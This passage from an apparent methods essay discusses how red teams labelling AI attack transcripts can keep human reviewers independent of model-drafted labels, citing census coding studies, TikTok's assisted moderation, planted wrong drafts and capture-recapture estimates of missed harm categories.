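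The office estimated its coding error rate at 2.5 per cent in 1973, when it used dependent checking, and at 3.2 per cent in 1974, when it used independent checking with virtually the same staff and instructions. The estimate probably rose because independent checking found more of the errors, not because the coding got worse. A red team that switches from draft review to blind labels should expect its figures to get worse in the same way, and should warn whoever reads them.

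For harm labels, the version that needs the fewest human readings uses the model as one of the two coders. One person labels each attack blind, and a second person reads only the attacks where that label differs from the model's. Lyberg describes the 1970 American and Swedish censuses using this sequence with human coders, because a third opinion adds nothing once two people agree. In the invented campaign, the blind label matches the model's draft label on 780 attacks, and 750 of those labels are right. If the second person is as accurate as the first and errs independently, about 909 attacks get the right majority label, and about 30 get three different answers for an expert to settle. This design takes 1,220 human readings, while ordinary review took 1,000 and produced 855 right labels.

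This workflow misses the attacks on which the person and the model agree and are both wrong, since nobody looks at them again. Harris and French had experts review codes while able to see the work of two coders. When the experts reviewed every code, they judged 4.11 per cent of the original coder's codes to be wrong. If only the errors on codes where the two coders disagreed are counted, the figure falls to 3.05 per cent, so about a quarter of the errors were on codes where the coders agreed. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed attacks would provide an estimate of that share for a given campaign.

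Majority votes can also be wrong. When two of the three original coders outvoted the third, an independent expert accepted the majority's code in about 80 per cent of cases and the lone coder's in 23 per cent, sometimes approving both. Lyberg repeats an example in which two hasty coders stop at the first instruction and outvote a careful coder who reads a later instruction that changes the code. The careful coder is then charged with an error. A codebook that says "label as fraud, and add 'targets vulnerable people' if the victim's age made them a target" makes the same mistake easy. American health statisticians tested whether poor coders generally dragged down good ones and found that they did not, but it must happen sometimes.

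Adjudicators can be influenced too. In the death-certificate study, the six experts judged that the original coders had made errors on 5.37 per cent of codes when the experts worked alone, and on 4.11 per cent when they had seen other coders' answers. Adjusting for the experts' own mistakes narrowed the gap to 4.27 against 3.60 per cent. It is safer for an adjudicator to choose her own label before she sees the two she is judging between.

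Harris and French also let their experts record more than one acceptable answer, with the preferred one first. The experts did so on about 4.5 per cent of certificates. For each cause of death that often came up in these doubtful cases, the researchers calculated an index of how much of its use was doubtful. About a third of these causes scored 0.25 or more. A red team could calculate the same index for its harm categories. If "manipulation" scored high, the team would know to rewrite that definition.

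In a hypothetical example from Lyberg, some coders err 10 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent. If checkers catch half of the errors whoever they are, the better coders should code and the weaker ones should check, which leaves 5 per cent of codes wrong instead of 10. Swedish managers resisted this arrangement. Red teams may well make the same mistake when they have their most knowledgeable person approve drafts, where she would catch fewer errors than her knowledge allows, and leave the blind labelling to others.

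### The short-video system in production

Chen and colleagues describe TikTok's labelling system, which combines a model with independent human labels on a large scale. Before the model was introduced, one person labelled each video under clear rules, such as those on clickbait, and quality staff rechecked a random sample. For subjective matters such as sexually suggestive content, two people labelled each video independently, and a third broke ties.

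In the assisted version of single review, the model's label stands if its estimated probability of a violation is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. Otherwise, a person labels the video. If the person and the model disagree, a second person labels it and the majority wins. In dual review, the model replaces one of the two people, so every video still gets at least one human label and the model cannot form a majority without a person. Chen's team considered adding a second model to save more labour, but found that models tend to give the same answer, so an extra vote would add little.

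The team tried many combinations of thresholds and looked for the one that gave the model the most videos while keeping quality at least as high as that of people working alone. For sexually suggestive content, that human standard was not very high, with an F1 of 0.73, and the model could in theory take over 38.2 per cent of the labour. The reported saving was 27 per cent there, 52 per cent for clickbait and 85 per cent for misleading promotions.

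The paper's written description doesn't specify whether the human labellers see the model's label, which is the detail that matters most here. The wording suggests that they label blind. In the manual process two people worked independently, and the assisted process replaces one of them with the model and leaves the rest unchanged. Comparing the two labels would also make little sense if one labeller had seen the other's. But if the tool does show the model's label, the check becomes ordinary draft review, and agreeing with the model closes the case. At the rates in the invented campaign, people would then confirm 60 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 15 per cent if they labelled blind.

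The checks on automatically accepted labels are a greater worry. Quality staff sample these labels at the same rate as human labels, and the team uses the model's written reasons internally for quality assurance. Staff who read those reasons before judging a video are doing dependent verification on labels that no other person has examined.

TikTok creators can appeal against moderation decisions, and the corrected labels go back into the training data. Red teams lack this safeguard because someone who writes an attack has no reason to appeal against its label. Even on TikTok, appeals mostly expose wrongful penalties, because creators have no reason to appeal when the system misses their violations.

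### A random share labelled blind

A team that cannot label every attack blind can do so for a random share and estimate how far the drafts shift the labels of reviewers who see them. Without a rule for acting on the result, the team may report it and carry on as before. The death-certificate office had such a rule. Two extra coders independently coded 10 per cent of the certificates in every batch of 2,000 to 4,000, and if the original coder's error rate was above 5 per cent, another coder redid the whole batch. In nine months, about 46 of 472 batches reached that level.

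The blind sample protects totals far better than it protects individual labels. Lyberg explains that wrong codes tend to cancel out in a census table, so the published number of miners may be nearly right. But a researcher who uses the same codes to find miners for a study of lung disease will contact people who never worked in a mine and miss many who did. Similarly, a blind sample might show a red team that 7 per cent of its attacks target vulnerable people without identifying the attacks that the reviewers missed, which the team needs to train a filter.

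The sample can miss rare categories entirely. If 10 of 1,000 attacks are of a new kind and the team labels 100 blind, there is about a one in three chance that the sample includes none of the 10.

The timing of the blind items may matter too. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with an AI felt less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. People might therefore label blind items less well than usual when these are scattered among assisted ones, and the comparison would understate how much the drafts hurt label quality. Putting the blind batch at the start of a shift would avoid part of the problem.

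### Planted wrong drafts

Mixing drafts known to be wrong into the queue can train reviewers as well as measure how many errors they fail to correct. Census offices used an earlier version of this idea, the master set, which is a collection of items whose correct codes the office already knows. Lyberg lists several uses for it, including training new coders, identifying those who need more practice, and noticing when a coder's work gets worse during production. Sweden built one for its 1970 census, and it proved most useful for teaching coders in the two weeks before they started real work. A red team could use planted drafts the same way, to show new reviewers during training which kinds of wrong label they accept.

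It is unclear whether planted errors make people more careful with the rest of the queue. In the death-certificate study, the dependent checkers knew that researchers would examine their work, and they overturned about 1.3 per cent of the correct codes. Checkers in earlier studies hardly ever did so, though this study also counted some changes that the office would normally have treated as a matter of taste. Reviewers who expect planted errors may overturn correct drafts in the same way. In a campaign with 800 correct drafts, 1.3 per cent is about ten labels. Catching an extra tenth of the 200 wrong drafts would more than offset that by correcting twenty.

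The choice of planted errors affects what reviewers learn to look for. *Trusting the Tool* gave language models invented notes about computer code. The models disputed false alarms but tended to believe false assurances that a safety check existed, and some models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 points. Mammogram readers who relied on unmarked scans behaved similarly. A set that contains only wrong categories teaches reviewers only to check the label in front of them, so it should also include harmful attacks marked "safe" and drafts that are correct but incomplete, like "fraud" alone on the bank message.

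Each planted draft needs an item whose correct label is already settled, and a reviewer has to spend time reading it. The team must then remove or correct the draft before anyone uses the data. Reviewers will recognise items they have seen before, so the set needs replacing. The team should also tell reviewers that some drafts are deliberately wrong, because hiding this risks losing their goodwill when they find out.

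### Several alternatives or a stated confidence

A tool can also show competing answers instead of a single one. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people who saw arguments for several legal provisions resisted wrong advice much better than those who saw one provision highlighted. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach with 192 people, using questions with two possible answers from fields the participants did not know. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants were told that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it.

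Those who read both arguments were more accurate where the model was wrong, but they had no overall advantage. If the two groups' overall accuracy was in fact equal, each point gained on the wrong answers came with a loss of about a third of a point on the right ones, which were three times as common. Two-sided arguments seem to reduce people's trust in good and bad answers alike, as deciding first did with the radiologists. They should help in categories where the model errs often, so a team could use them only there.

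Letting reviewers question the model about its draft looks less promising. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Much of the original success could still have come from people answering what they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest, which produces good scores without any ability to catch the model's mistakes. In their second study, people grew more confident in the model's answers after searching the internet, even when the answers were wrong.

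Showing reviewers the model's confidence has a weak record as a safeguard. In the meal experiment, the obstacles worked better than designs such as the note "The AI is X % confident". The radiologists had a confidence score for every finding, and the group that saw the scores immediately still drifted towards the AI. People also cannot check a percentage against a transcript. TikTok's program makes better use of the number by using it to decide who should look at a video, which doesn't require showing the number to anyone.

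Neither device can list a consideration that the model did not generate. A choice between "fraud" and "privacy" may help a reviewer apply the codebook, but the victim's age won't appear unless the model included it. The clinicians in Levy's study searched less when software gave them a short list that usually contained the answer.

### Listing the categories before the model does

When a model drafts a whole list of categories, a reviewer can keep their judgment independent by writing their own list first. The reviewer reads a random sample of transcripts, notes the kinds of harm they contain, and only then opens the model's list and merges the two. Reading 150 transcripts at a minute each takes two and a half hours. Because two of Choi's experts had worked without GPT-4's list, the experts recovered five topics it had left out.

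Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many fish in a second catch carry marks. If the lists have a and b entries and share m, the estimated total is

a × b / m.

Suppose a person lists 20 categories, the model lists 22, and 15 appear on both lists. The person found 15 of the model's 22, or 68 per cent. If she also found 68 per cent of all categories, there are about 29 in total. The two lists together contain 27, so about two are missing from both. A standard formula for small samples gives a margin of roughly 4 either way, so about six could be missing.

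Now suppose she reads the model's list first, then names 17 categories, 16 of them shared. She has named 16 of the model's 22, or 73 per cent, so the estimated total is 17 × 22 / 16, or about 23. The two lists together also contain 23, so nothing seems to be missing, and the margin shrinks to between 1 and 2. The combined list now looks more certain to be complete, even though it lacks four categories she would have found alone.

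Akter's study of school improvement plans gives a real example, though with very small numbers. The pair without drafts listed 15 topics, four of which were among the model's eight. That overlap gives an estimated total of about 30 topics, of which the pair and the model had found 19 between them. The pair that had both the model's list and a warning about bias listed 11 topics and shared seven with the model, which gives an estimated total of between 12 and 13, with 12 found. A team using the warned pair's list would have concluded that its search was almost finished, although the pair without drafts had found 15 topics on their own.

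The method assumes that the person's chance of finding a category does not depend on whether the model found it. That assumption fails if the person reads the model's list first, or if the two share blind spots. For example, there might be 24 easy categories that the person and the model each have an 80% chance of finding, and 12 hard ones that each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each list will have about 22 categories, with 16 in common. The method then estimates a total of between 29 and 30, close to the first example, but the true total is 36.

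In red teaming, the person and the model are likely to miss some of the same attacks. They may read the same sample, sort attacks by subject as people usually do, and overlook attacks that work through someone else's AI assistant. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum. Giving the person a different sample from the model's, including transcripts that fit no cluster, would make the two lists more independent. The lists must also be equally detailed. If the model lists "financial scams" where the person lists three kinds of scam, someone must decide how many matches that makes, and the decision changes the estimate.

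Even a good list of categories needs a place for cases it doesn't cover. Swedish census staff in 1970 avoided the "non-specified" codes for fear of filling the tables with vague entries, so coders forced unclear answers into precise categories. For 1975, the agency planned to use those codes more often and to collect full information on a sample of the vague cases. A red team can likewise read a sample of its "Other" cases after each campaign and use a large "Other" category to find new categories.

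### Time saved and harmful text read

These workflows give up the time the model saved. If an attack takes a minute to label without a draft, and drafts cut that time by 25 per cent, as they did for the news experts in Gu's study, reviewers need about 12.5 hours for 1,000 attacks. One blind label per attack takes nearly 17 hours, and a second reader for the disagreements brings the total to about 20. For a collection as large as Ganguli's, the extra 7.5 hours per thousand add up to some 300 hours. A careful team might spend that time once, but nobody would do the same for two million items.

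Some designs add less time. Judging first added none for the radiologists. Labelling 10 per cent blind adds less than two hours per thousand, and having a person write their own category list adds an afternoon per campaign. TikTok's savings come mostly from videos that no person opens, so a team can label the rest blind and still save labour. Suppose the model settles 300 of the 1,000 attacks on its own, people label the other 700 blind, and the team also checks 30 of the 300 blind. Including second readings where labels differ, this takes about 15.5 hours, three more than draft review.

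This arrangement moves the risk to the 300 labels accepted automatically. If 3 per cent of them are wrong, a blind check of 30 has a 40 per cent chance of finding no errors. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day, so checking even a small share soon reveals a problem, but a red team with a thousand attacks has to check a larger share. A model can also give a wrong label with high confidence when an attack is new, for example by labelling a hidden instruction as ordinary fraud. Automatic acceptance is safest in categories where earlier blind labels have shown the model to be reliable.

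The other objection is that independent review exposes people to more harmful material. A single blind label adds no reading, because a reviewer who approves drafts properly reads the same transcripts, but second readers add 220 readings in the invented campaign. Chen's team argues that automatic acceptance cuts annotators' exposure to distressing videos, which seems plausible, though they give no measurements. The remaining annotators would see only the uncertain cases, which may be less graphic but demand closer attention. A team that lets reviewers skip transcripts, as Ganguli's did, should record the skips, because an attack that several people decline to read has no human label.
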